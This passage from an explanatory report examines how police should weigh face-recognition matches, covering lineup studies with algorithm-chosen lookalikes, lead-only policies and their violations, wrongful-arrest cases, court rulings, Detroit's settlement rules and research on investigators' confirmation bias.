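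A passer-by who saw the burglar leave now picks Tagg from a lineup. If witnesses are six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, the odds that Tagg is guilty rise to 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83%. But if witnesses often pick innocent lookalikes too, the ratio might be only 1.5, which would raise the probability to just 55%.

The detective then checks Tagg's claim that he spent the rest of the evening at his sister's. Her broadband router logged his phone from ten until one in the morning. Tagg could have left the phone there and gone out again, so the log does not make his guilt impossible. Suppose that such a record is twenty times likelier if he is innocent. Dividing the odds of 1.23 by 20 gives 0.06, and the probability falls to 6%. (To keep the sums short, this leaves out the restaurant receipt.)

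| Evidence | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the candidate list | 0.82 | 45% |
| Lineup pick, ratio 6 | 4.91 | 83% |
| Lineup pick, ratio 1.5 | 1.23 | 55% |
| Router log after the pick with ratio 6 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Router log after the pick with ratio 1.5 | 0.06 | 6% |

The log matters more than the pick even if the detective overrates the pick. With the ratio of 6, Tagg is still probably innocent.

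The 50% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the burglar had only a 20% chance of being in the database, the top candidate would be the burglar 18% of the time, and the lineup pick with a ratio of 6 would raise that to 57%. Police seldom know the chance that the burglar is in the database. The nearest real estimate is for lineups in general. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*, a statistical model of real police lineups in Houston estimated that 35% contained the guilty person.

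### Lineups with a lookalike in them

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured how often witnesses pick the wrong person when a face search has ranked that person first. Each of 104 students at the University of Notre Dame studied a man's face by sorting photographs into those that showed him and those that did not. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time and could pick one or none.

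Some lineups contained the man the student had studied. For the others, the researchers ran a face search through a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs that did not include him and put the top result in his place, so the "suspect" was always an innocent lookalike. The five other faces, known as fillers, stayed the same.

| Suspect in the lineup | Students who picked the suspect | Guilty-to-innocent ratio |
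|---|---|---|
| The man they had studied | 54.9% | – |
| Top result from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 6.7 |
| Top result from 5,000 photographs | 8.7% | 6.3 |
| Top result from 24,000 photographs | 20.2% | 2.7 |

The last column divides 54.9% by the rate for each lookalike. The ratio is close to the 6 in Tagg's example for the two smaller galleries, but it is 2.7 for the largest, which would raise his 45% to 69%. The 1.5 in his example is a guess about even larger databases. The database that police searched in the Robert Williams case held about 49 million photographs, and nobody has measured how witnesses respond to the best lookalike from a database that size.

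The fillers gave the lookalike little protection. As the gallery grew, the software rated the lookalike as more similar to the culprit, while the lookalike's similarity to the fillers stayed about the same. Students picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as they picked the average filler. Researchers often estimate the risk to an innocent suspect by dividing all the wrong picks equally among the faces in the lineup, which assumes the lineup isn't biased against the suspect. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* gives a figure of 4.9% for six-person lineups using this method. For the Notre Dame lineups with the largest gallery, the same method would give 10.4%, about half the rate at which students picked the lookalike.

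*Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects*, an experiment with 8,925 participants, found that when a suspect stands out in a lineup, witnesses are more willing to pick that person and worse at telling a guilty suspect from an innocent one. Police normally deal with this by choosing fillers who resemble the suspect. After a face search, they would need fillers who resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does, and the obvious place to find them is the rest of the candidate list. But the real offender might be on that list, ranked below the suspect, and could end up in the lineup as a filler.

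Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make mistaken witnesses more confident, but their evidence for this is weaker. Students who picked anyone from a lineup with the lookalike from the 24,000-photograph gallery averaged 6.2 on a ten-point confidence scale, compared with 5.4 for the 5,000-photograph gallery and 5.8 for the 500-photograph one. Only the difference between the 24,000- and 5,000-photograph galleries was statistically significant. Students who picked someone when the right man was present averaged 7.5, so confidence was still somewhat informative.

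The ratio of 2.7 is also rough, because it rests on 21 picks of a lookalike in 104 lineups, and the culprits in the lineups with the largest gallery were partly different from those in the lineups that contained the right man. All eight culprits were Black men, and the searches used clear booking photographs. The students had also studied the face for minutes and saw the lineup almost immediately, whereas a witness in a real case may have seen the face for a few seconds and then waited months for the lineup.

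### Testing other kinds of evidence

To judge whether a piece of evidence is independent of a face match, it helps to ask how often it would turn up against an innocent person who happened to look like the offender, and whether its source would have reported the same thing if nobody had run the search.

Running a second algorithm on the same image is a poor way to rule out a lookalike, because it works from the same pixels and different algorithms tend to make related mistakes. Geradts found that the systems largely agreed on which ancestry groups produced the most false matches, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 on simulated video. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, three pairs of different people came up in the samples for two of the four algorithms, although the researchers had almost nine million comparisons to draw from. If they sampled at random, that is more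 overlap than unrelated errors would produce. But if the second algorithm searches the same database and ranks Tagg 300th, the first result looks much more like a chance resemblance, and the second result is exculpatory.

An officer's own visual comparison has the same weakness. The officer compares the image the software used with a photograph the software chose, usually knowing the software's result. In the Robert Williams case, a security guard who had not seen the theft picked him from a set of photographs. Somebody who saw the offender in person can also draw on their own memory, which did not come from the camera. An officer's comparison is still worth making because it may reveal a difference that rules the candidate out, such as a tattoo, a scar or six inches of height, but an apparent match strengthens the lead only slightly.

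Suppose police publish Tagg's name and photograph, and a caller says she saw him near the flat that night. Without the publicity, she might not have called, or might have described someone else. *On the Presumption of Evidentiary Independence* describes an experiment showing how strongly such information can influence a witness. Participants saw a staged theft and then viewed a lineup that did not include the thief. Two days later, the experimenters told them that certain lineup members had confessed or denied guilt. Of those who had picked one person and then heard that another had confessed, 61% changed their pick. Of those who had picked nobody, half then chose the person they were told had confessed.

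Real case files show a similar pattern. *Confessions That Corrupt*, an analysis of the Innocence Project's DNA exonerations, found that cases with a false confession were more likely than eyewitness cases to contain several kinds of bad evidence, most often faulty forensic science. This does not prove that the confessions caused the other errors, but if they did, that would explain why a case against an innocent person can seem to have so much support.

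The caller's tip can still contain independent information. If she mentions that the burglar dropped a blue glove, and police found one but never announced it, she did not learn that from the publicity. Her tip is also independent of the software if she rang before police published anything and named Tagg because she knows him well. She might still have mistaken a stranger for him, but people recognise those they know far better than they match photographs of strangers.

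Phone location data passes both tests. A network operator records the phone's position whether or not anyone runs a face search, and looking like the burglar does not make a person's phone more likely to be near the burglary. But independent evidence can be weak. Tagg lives near the chemist's, so his phone would be in the area on most nights even if he were innocent, and the likelihood ratio would be only slightly above 1. For a suspect who lives a hundred miles away, the same record might have a ratio in the hundreds. The record is also no longer independent if an officer chose Tagg from the candidate list because he lived nearby, since it would then mostly repeat the reason for choosing him.

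When the gallery consists of custody photographs, a previous arrest does not corroborate a match. Everyone in the gallery has an arrest on file, so an innocent lookalike would have one too, as Alvi Choudhury did, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Tagg's old theft conviction may be some evidence, if burglars have such convictions more often than other people in the gallery. When the gallery consists of driving licences, people without a record can also appear on the list, but many innocent people have a record, so it is still only modest evidence.

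### The cost of requiring independence

If police acted only on independent evidence, some guilty people would go free. A fraudster's only trace may be a face on a bank's camera. A lineup pick after a face search is still evidence, since even a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds of guilt.

Some research suggests that confident witnesses deserve more trust than this account gives them. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, by Wixted and Mickes, reviews the Houston study, which reported that high-confidence suspect identifications were highly reliable even though an estimated 65% of the lineups contained an innocent suspect. That is a good reason not to dismiss lineups. But nobody knows who was guilty in real lineups, so the result depends on a model. It would apply to suspects found by a face search only if the innocent suspects in Houston resembled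 the offenders about as closely as the software's candidates do.

Suppose police run 100 searches like Tagg's, and witnesses behave as the students did with the largest gallery. The top candidate is the offender in 45 searches, and witnesses pick him in about 25 of them. In the other 55 the top candidate is innocent, and witnesses pick him in about 11. If police arrest whenever a witness picks the top candidate, they will arrest about 25 offenders and 11 innocent people, whereas if they ignore the picks and have no other evidence, they will arrest nobody.

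Investigators can usually get other evidence by asking the suspect where he was and checking his answer against a bank statement, a work rota or a phone record. Suppose that these checks find an alibi record for 60% of innocent suspects and 3% of guilty ones, the same twenty-to-one ratio as for the router log. About 7 of the 11 innocent suspects would avoid arrest, and so would about one of the 25 offenders. Of the 28 remaining suspects, 24 would be offenders, or 86%, compared with 69% before the checks. A search for an alibi that finds nothing is therefore independent corroboration, provided that it would probably have found one if the suspect were innocent. Checking phone records, for example, adds nothing if the phone was switched off.

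The 60% figure is invented, and the true one surely varies by crime. Alibi checks work best when the suspect lives far away, as several people in the known cases did, and work badly when the suspect was home alone near the crime scene. Questioning may also warn a guilty suspect, while obtaining bank or phone records usually requires a legal order and intrudes on the privacy of someone who may be innocent. Even after the checks, four of the 28 remaining suspects are innocent, and police need evidence that does not depend on a face, such as fingerprints, DNA or the stolen goods, to separate them from the offenders.

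## Police rules for acting on an AI lead

Police departments that use face recognition usually have a written rule against relying on it alone. The rule typically calls a match "a lead only," meaning officers may use it to decide whom to investigate but need other evidence before arresting anyone. Officers in St. Louis, New York and Florence, Kentucky, worked under such a rule when they arrested people who turned out to be innocent. Some legislatures and one court settlement have since added stricter rules about lineups, warrant applications and second opinions.

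### The lead-only rule and its record

The St. Louis policy describes search results as "nonscientific" and warns officers not to make them the sole basis for any decision. New York's police policy states that a match does not establish probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest or a warrant. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025), an association of local governments, publishes a template policy with the same rule for its members. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* points out that vendors also write this rule into their contracts, often in capital letters.

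Laws in a few states, including Washington and Maryland, forbid police to use a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland also requires additional evidence that officers obtained independently. In the European Union, Article 26(10) of the AI Act bars police from relying solely on a face search of recorded images to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

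A sole-basis rule, which bars police from acting on a match alone, is weak because almost any additional evidence satisfies it, including a lineup pick or an officer's opinion that two photographs look alike. When California legislators considered such a rule in 2024, critics, including several men whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, thought it left officers too much leeway, according to Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*.

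The best evidence on whether officers follow the rule is a January 2025 Washington Post review, which found that 15 of 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence. The 15 were in 12 states, and in most cases the arrests violated the department's own policy. Another 17 departments shared records with too little detail to judge. The share of all 40 departments that made such an arrest is therefore between 38%, if none of the 17 did, and 80%, if all of them did. Both figures are high for a rule that takes little effort to follow, but they don't show how often each department broke it.

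Police reports the Post obtained suggest why officers broke the rule. One referred to an uncorroborated result as a "100% match", and another recorded that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a thief. Some departments said their officers can tell whether two photographs show the same person. An officer who believes that will think he has checked the lead himself, so he will not think he is breaking a lead-only rule. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor responsible for Florence, told the Post that officers must be allowed "to use common sense and available methods". Police there had arrested people without independent corroboration in four cases. One defendant pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open.

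### Alain Vizcay Osorio

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, using what was probably a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and he left. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, from the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), uses the lawsuit and press reports to describe what happened next. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man.

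The man at the counter could not have been both of them, so the Facebook result was exculpatory evidence for Osorio. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. It alleges that Osorio and the man in the footage had different haircuts, head shapes and features, and had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

The Florence department's policy allowed officers to use a match as a lead but not to establish identity. Kilmer nevertheless applied for an arrest warrant and wrote that he had identified the suspect with "investigatory tools", without mentioning the software or, it appears, the second man. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 (ID Tech puts the arrest in 2024) and took him to Kentucky, where he faced felony forgery charges. He spent more than two weeks in jail before his release on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he proved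 that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man walked into the bank.

Osorio sued Kilmer in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. He argued that no earlier ruling had clearly forbidden what Osorio accused him of.

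In early November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech, he wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. He also saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached Osorio. Kilmer therefore has no qualified immunity at this stage.

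Kilmer may still win on the facts, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Other courts need not follow the ruling, which came from a district judge. Breaking the department's policy was not in itself unconstitutional, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) that an arrest can satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which governs searches and seizures, even when state law forbids it. The alleged lack of any other evidence exposed Kilmer to liability.

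In September 2025 Porcha Woodruff lost a similar suit over her arrest in Detroit, where a witness had also picked her from a photo lineup. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found her arrest and time in jail "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the claims against the officer who had prepared the warrant request. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. An officer who goes straight from a match to a lineup may thus be safer from a lawsuit than one who skips the lineup, although the lineup may add little evidence of guilt.

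### Detroit and Indiana

Detroit has closed that gap for its own officers. Robert Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement in June 2024, and its terms are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the city may not propose changes that weaken its protections before then.

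Detroit officers may run a face search only on a still image, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Under these rules, police could not search for the man who stole watches in the Williams case, and they could search for the burglar in Owen Tagg's case only if he was armed or somebody was at home.

Police must establish probable cause by methods other than face recognition. A match and a lineup pick are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request without "additional independent reliable evidence". Police may not hold a lineup until they have an independent and reliable reason to suspect the person. The lineup may not use a photograph from the face recognition search, the officer in charge must not know which face is the suspect's, and nobody may tell the witness about the software.

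Examiners must write a report on each lead, and officers must attach it to any warrant request. The report must include the original image and any edited version, list anything that makes the image unreliable, such as low light or a partly covered face, and state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. The number of photographs is useful because a lookalike's other photographs tend to rank lower. The directive does not require the report to include the other candidates or their scores, so a judge in a case like Osorio's might still not learn about the second man.

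Any violation of the directive counts as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. The department's civil rights division also had 180 days to review every arrest or warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, record whether independent evidence supported it, and notify the prosecutor of cases that had none.

Indiana has put the lineup rule into statute. Under *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), part of the Indiana Code's chapter on eyewitness procedures, police who have identified a suspect with the technology may not conduct a lineup unless they have other evidence to support their suspicion. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) summarises an act that set rules for lineups and took effect on 1 July 2025.

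Indiana's text is narrower than Detroit's because it governs the lineup rather than the arrest. It also calls for "other evidence" without saying that the evidence must be "independent" and "reliable", so an officer might argue that his own comparison of the photographs or an old conviction counts. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

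Neither Detroit nor Indiana requires officers to check an alibi. Detroit's directive mentions phone data and a timeline of events as possible corroboration, and either could reveal that a suspect was in another state. But an officer may satisfy the directive with some other item and never look at them. English rules come closer, since investigators must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect. Under guidance in Code G, the official code on arrests, a constable should also consider any available information that might dispel the suspicion, including the person's own claims of innocence, before deciding to arrest. Alvi Choudhury offered evidence of this kind at his front door, though the police maintain that his arrest was lawful.

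### Second reviewers

In Detroit, an examiner who finds a lead must "corroborate" it with a second examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign. The department described these to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) as "three independent sign offs". All three people compare the same two photographs, so their sign-offs don't rest on independent evidence, even if the people may be independent of each other.

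When British police search custody photographs in the Police National Database, Home Office practice is that a trained operator and the investigating officer each inspect every possible match by eye. Two people may well have looked at Choudhury's photograph, and the force that arrested him still relied on officers' "own visual assessment" to defend the arrest.

The database also has a minimum score, set by police chiefs, below which it returns no candidates. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that chiefs had raised the minimum after tests found racial bias, then reversed the change a month later when forces complained of losing leads. The higher minimum had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, but the reported figures do not show how many. Akiko Hart, director of the civil liberties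 group Liberty (2026), cited the episode as a reason not to let police "mark their own homework".

When a suspect in England disputes an eyewitness's identification, another official code, Code D, normally requires police to hold a video lineup in which the other faces should resemble the suspect. The code has no separate procedure for suspects found by software, so it does not prohibit officers from going straight from a match to a witness.

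Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is the best-known rule on second reviewers. It covers systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state can therefore exempt its police, even though their mistakes can put people in jail. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027. It does not apply in the United Kingdom.

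### What officers must tell the judge

*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) provides the main American remedy when an officer gives a judge a false account to get a warrant. Police in Delaware had searched Jerome Franks's flat after an officer swore that two people at Franks's workplace had described his usual clothes, which matched a rape victim's description of her attacker. Franks wanted to show that neither person had ever spoken to that officer, but the state courts refused to hear the evidence.

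The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing if he makes a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement in the warrant affidavit, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. An honest or careless mistake is not enough. At the hearing, the defendant must prove the officer's fault on the balance of probabilities. The judge then strikes out the false statement and considers whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause. If it doesn't, the warrant is void and the prosecution cannot use what the search found.

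Lower courts apply the same reasoning to omissions, except that the judge adds the missing fact instead of deleting a false one. The appeals courts have made claims about omissions harder to prove. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), an FBI agent did not tell the magistrate that six eyewitnesses had failed to pick Colkley from a set of photos. The federal appeals court for Maryland and its neighbours upheld the conviction because the agent had not meant to mislead anyone and the rest of his affidavit was strong enough to support the warrant. The court worried that officers would otherwise have to guess at all the information that might help a suspect. The appeals court for Michigan, Ohio and Kentucky has asked for strong evidence that the officer intended to mislead.

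The facts below from Robert Dillon's case are still allegations, but they show how the test works. A court would start with the "93% match" and the lineup pick in the investigator's application, and add the plate search that found nothing, Dillon's distant address, his denial and the restaurant manager's remark about a regular customer. It would then ask whether a sensible magistrate who saw all of this would still have found probable cause. Judge Meredith reasoned similarly about Osorio's warrant.

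The test can perversely favour an officer who investigates less, because he cannot deliberately or recklessly omit what he never learned. There would be one fewer omission to hold against Dillon's investigator if he had never run the plate search. The officer in Woodruff's case benefited from not having known of the exculpatory evidence at first. *Franks* applies only to evidence that police have already gathered and does not require them to gather more.

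Excluding evidence helps only people against whom police found some. After a homicide in Cleveland in February 2024, a state intelligence unit ran an image from a shop's camera through Clearview AI. According to the ACLU of Ohio, the search returned what police later described in testimony as "multiple photos of multiple people", including a man named Tolbert. Police got a warrant for his home without telling the judge about the search, and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. The trial judge excluded the evidence because of the omission, as Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reported, and prosecutors appealed. If police find nothing, the person they searched or arrested can only sue.

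Virginia's law instead keeps a match out of any affidavit meant to establish probable cause, but lets a defendant use one as exculpatory evidence. This makes sense because a match to a second person weakens the case against the first, even if it could not support an arrest. But the ban can mislead judges. A judge who reads that a witness picked the suspect from a lineup will overrate the identification without knowing that software chose him because he looked like the culprit. Detroit's attached report avoids this problem because the judge learns how police found the suspect, though the match still cannot support probable cause.

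### Testing the argument for lead-only rules

The argument for letting police use face search under a lead-only rule has five premises:

1. A face search can supply a name when police have only a picture.
2. The person it names is often innocent, so police should not arrest on the result alone.
3. Officers who know this will look for other evidence before they act.
4. That evidence will show whether the software was right.
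5. If officers skip the step, a supervisor, prosecutor or judge will stop the case.

The software can supply names, but how often they are right in ordinary police work is unknown, because no independent tests have used the poor images that officers actually submit. This uncertainty is the reason for caution about arrests, and police, vendors and campaigners all accept that a match alone is not enough to justify one.

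The Post's review and Osorio's case both weaken the claim that officers will look for other evidence. In Osorio's case, the department's own policy required them to.

When officers do look, the evidence they find may not distinguish the guilty from the innocent. After the search, the probability of Tagg's guilt was 45%. Suppose that his phone's presence near the chemist's, which is close to his home, has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and that his old theft conviction has a ratio of 1.5. Together they raise the probability to about 57%. A detective could list two items of corroboration from sources other than the software and still have a 43% chance of having the wrong man. A rule that requires only supporting evidence lets him stop before he has asked Tagg's sister about her router.

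Supervisors, prosecutors and judges could in principle catch such cases, but only if a rule like Detroit's requires police to show them the match and its weaknesses.

### Rules or a ban

Police and vendors blame misuse for the wrongful arrests. The Post found that in most of them, basic checks would probably have eliminated the suspect beforehand. An officer who arrests on an unchecked tip from the public makes the same mistake, and nobody proposes to ban tips. If facial recognition were banned, detectives would go back to circulating stills and asking colleagues whom they recognise, a method whose error rate nobody has measured either. A ban would also leave some victims without a suspect. Bakke, a law enforcement official whose office uses the technology under a lead-only policy, told Minnesota legislators that an outright ban "deprives the public and victims of the benefits", according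 to the Minnesota House of Representatives.

Face search can also find evidence of innocence. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged over a fatal car crash, said he had been the passenger. The New York Times reported in 2022 that his lawyer had used Clearview AI to identify the stranger who pulled him out of the passenger seat. Prosecutors dropped the charge.

Campaigners for a ban answer that a match affects the rest of the investigation. Yu and Wessler argue that the lookalikes it produces mislead the witnesses and officers asked to check the result, and they trace at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way. Comparing a match to a tip understates the problem, because an unreliable tipster rarely names the best lookalike among millions of people. Yu and Wessler add that the arrests continued even though departments had policies and disclaimers throughout. More than 20 American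 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using the technology. In 2025 a New York Senate committee voted 5–2 for a statewide ban on police use of biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *New York senate committee advances ban on police use of biometric surveillance*.

Some positions fall in between. Liberty has called for a halt to the British rollout until safeguards and independent oversight exist. Jones's *The Face of Criminality* (2026) proposes regulating the searches themselves through warrants. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls police use in any form "deeply problematic" but the Detroit rules the best in the nation.

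The campaigners are right about lineups and officers' comparisons, but their argument does not apply to independent evidence such as a work rota or a phone record. To justify a full ban, they also have to show that police will not follow a rule requiring such evidence. The Post's findings support them on the plain lead-only rule, but Detroit's rules are newer and much harder to ignore. The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrests made after those rules took effect. This is weak evidence in the rules' favour, because such cases can take years to surface and Detroit now permits fewer searches. The audit of Detroit's older cases would show how often officers there had arrested people without independent evidence, but the settlement does not require anyone to publish the results.

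## Confirmation bias in investigators

Rules like Detroit's make officers look for evidence beyond a face match, but an officer who already believes the match will tend to look for evidence that agrees with it. This is confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines as looking for evidence, or interpreting it, in a way that is "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". He stresses that it is usually unwitting. A detective with confirmation bias believes he is weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a lawyer who knowingly argues one side of a case.

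Confirmation bias has three parts. In biased search, investigators look mainly where they are likely to find support for their theory, and never gather the rest of the evidence. In biased interpretation, they take ambiguous evidence as support. In biased weighing, they recognise that an item counts against their theory but give it less weight than an equally strong item in its favour.

### The Schiedam park murder

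In June 2000 a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, the Netherlands. He killed a girl, but her friend, a boy, survived by playing dead and asked a man named Kees B. for help. B. called the emergency services, and police interviewed him as a witness. According to In-Mind's *From Pervasive Beliefs To Wrongful Convictions*, he became the suspect after a police employee used the police database to look into a private matter, sexual advances that B. had made to a minor.

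Police had good evidence that B. was innocent. The boy had described the attacker in detail, and B. looked different. Several witnesses had seen another man in the park who did fit the description. DNA from the scene could not have been B.'s. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) add in *What happened and what proves you wrong?* that data from a tachograph, which records a vehicle's journeys, showed that B. could not have reached the park in time.

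B. confessed but soon withdrew the confession, and his account of the crime was very different from the boy's. Police went on interrogating him intensively for four months, and a court convicted him. Years later another man confessed, and his DNA matched DNA from the scene. Some of the officers involved still believe the conviction was correct, according to In-Mind.

### Search, reading and weighing

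The four months of interrogation are an example of biased search. Questioning B. further might produce another confession, but it could not identify the man other witnesses had seen.

In the classic experiment on biased search, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. People typically guessed something like "successive even numbers" and tested the guess only with sets such as 8, 10, 12. Those sets all fitted, but the rule was any three ascending numbers. People could learn that their guess was wrong only by trying a set it ruled out, such as 3, 8, 11.

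Looking for what a theory predicts can be a fair way to test it. A detective who asks whether Owen Tagg's phone was near the flat on the night of the burglary is testing a prediction of guilt, because the answer could be no. His search is biased if he asks only questions whose answers would be the same whether Tagg was guilty or innocent. Nickerson notes that people often consider how well an observation fits their theory without considering how likely it would be if the theory were false.

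A biased search can also create evidence. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003), Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky had 52 people question 52 suspects, some of whom had committed a mock theft. They led some interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty and others to expect that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession, particularly when the suspect was innocent. Neutral observers who reviewed the recordings then rated the suspects in this group as guiltier, even though both groups contained equal numbers of guilty people. An officer who reviewed such a recording might well think his opinion was independent of the interrogator's, when the interrogator's expectations had influenced it.

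Investigators can only read evidence in a biased way if it is ambiguous. B.'s confession was ambiguous because its mismatch with the boy's account could mean that a guilty man was lying about the details or that an innocent man was guessing them. In a 2008 experiment by Karl Ask and colleagues, police recruits judged a witness's identification, made from ten metres away, to be reliable if it fitted their theory of the suspect's guilt and unreliable if it did not.

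FIU News' *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) describes similar results from Steve Charman, a psychologist at Florida International University. Officers who believed early on that a suspect was guilty tended to see further evidence as more incriminating than it was. Some officers saw exonerating evidence first. They began with low estimates of guilt but raised them after reading a series of ambiguous items, such as an alibi and a composite sketch. This suggests that a lot of ambiguous evidence can itself make a suspect look guilty, an effect distinct from confirmation bias because these officers moved away from their first impression.

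*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) measured how people interpret evidence separately from how much weight they give it. In the study, 24 employees of a research company judged what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They read 60 items of evidence in four batches, estimated after each batch how likely each of three explanations was, and rated how far each item supported or contradicted each explanation. Their current beliefs did not affect whether they thought an item supported or contradicted an explanation, but they gave more weight to items that confirmed those beliefs. If detectives behave the same way, showing them exculpatory evidence won't be enough, because they may recognize it as exculpatory and still give it too little weight. The sample was small, however, and no participant was investigating a real suspect.

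### Strong suspicion, misconduct and one-sided files

A detective with strong evidence against a suspect is right to be sceptical of a weak alibi. Suppose one detective thinks Tagg is 95% likely to be guilty, and a colleague who has seen less of the file puts it at 50%. Tagg's sister then says he was with her all evening. She would certainly say so if it were true, and there is an even chance she would say so to protect him if it were false. Her statement therefore halves the odds of guilt, so the first detective should go from 95% to about 90%, and the second from 50% to 33%.

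The first detective can reasonably conclude that the sister is probably lying. But he would be wrong to dismiss her statement entirely because he already believes Tagg is guilty, and so remain 95% confident. A strong prior belief affects the final probability, but not how much a given piece of evidence should change the odds.

Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which Army intelligence analysts estimated which of three routes an enemy would use for an attack. The analysts received three rounds of reports, each with three items supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral items. This balanced evidence should have left them about as confident as before, but their confidence tended to rise, which suggests confirmation bias. They sometimes explained contrary reports as enemy deception.

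The order of evidence shouldn't affect the final estimate of guilt, but Wallace (2015) found that, among 166 sworn police officers, those who read the exculpatory evidence before the incriminating evidence ended up less convinced of the suspect's guilt.

The initial suspicion of Kees B. was reasonable. He had been near the scene, and Lenz and colleagues write that he had made sexual advances to another boy in the same park. But the description, the other man and the travel data should each have lowered the odds that he was guilty, probably by a lot.

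Misconduct differs from confirmation bias because the person knows what he is doing. In the Schiedam case, the prosecutor told the defence and the judges that there was no DNA from another man. Confirmation bias might explain why somebody thought that DNA unimportant, but it cannot explain denying that it existed. Nickerson writes that the line between unwitting and deliberate selection of evidence is hard to draw, and it is rarely clear from published accounts of the face recognition cases which occurred. The investigator who, according to Robert Dillon's lawyers, left the blank plate search out of the warrant application may have hidden it or may have thought it irrelevant. The difference matters for the remedy, since a reminder to consider innocence could help an officer who overlooked something but would not stop one who was hiding it.

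People often use "tunnel vision" to mean confirmation bias, but *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) uses it for a longer process, in which a person forms a belief, feels uncomfortable when something contradicts it, and then protects it by favouring evidence that agrees. An organisation can go wrong in a similar way even if most of its members reason fairly. If detectives collect mainly incriminating evidence, a prosecutor who weighs the file fairly will still overestimate the suspect's guilt. Dutch judges told Maegherman that when one witness has identified a suspect and another has failed to recognise him, the summary prepared for the judge may mention only the identification.

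In an older German experiment that she describes, judges read identical trial records after seeing preliminary information about the case. Of those who had first seen mainly incriminating information, 82% would have convicted, compared with 53% of those who had seen less incriminating material. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because the first group had read more evidence of guilt. Even so, whoever decides what goes into the first file has a large influence on the verdict.

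### Naming a suspect, then arguing against the choice

Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth tested what happens when people commit to a suspect early. They had participants read a murder file and asked them halfway through who they thought had done it. Nearly everyone named the obvious suspect. A stronger suspect emerged in the second half, but participants still tended to suspect the first man, according to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

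A 2009 study by O'Brien compared people who named a suspect with people who read the same file without naming one. Those who named a suspect were more biased in what they remembered, how they interpreted ambiguous evidence and which lines of inquiry they chose. O'Brien then tested several remedies. Participants who had to say why their suspect might be innocent showed no more bias than those who had never named one, but having participants name two more suspects did not reduce the bias.

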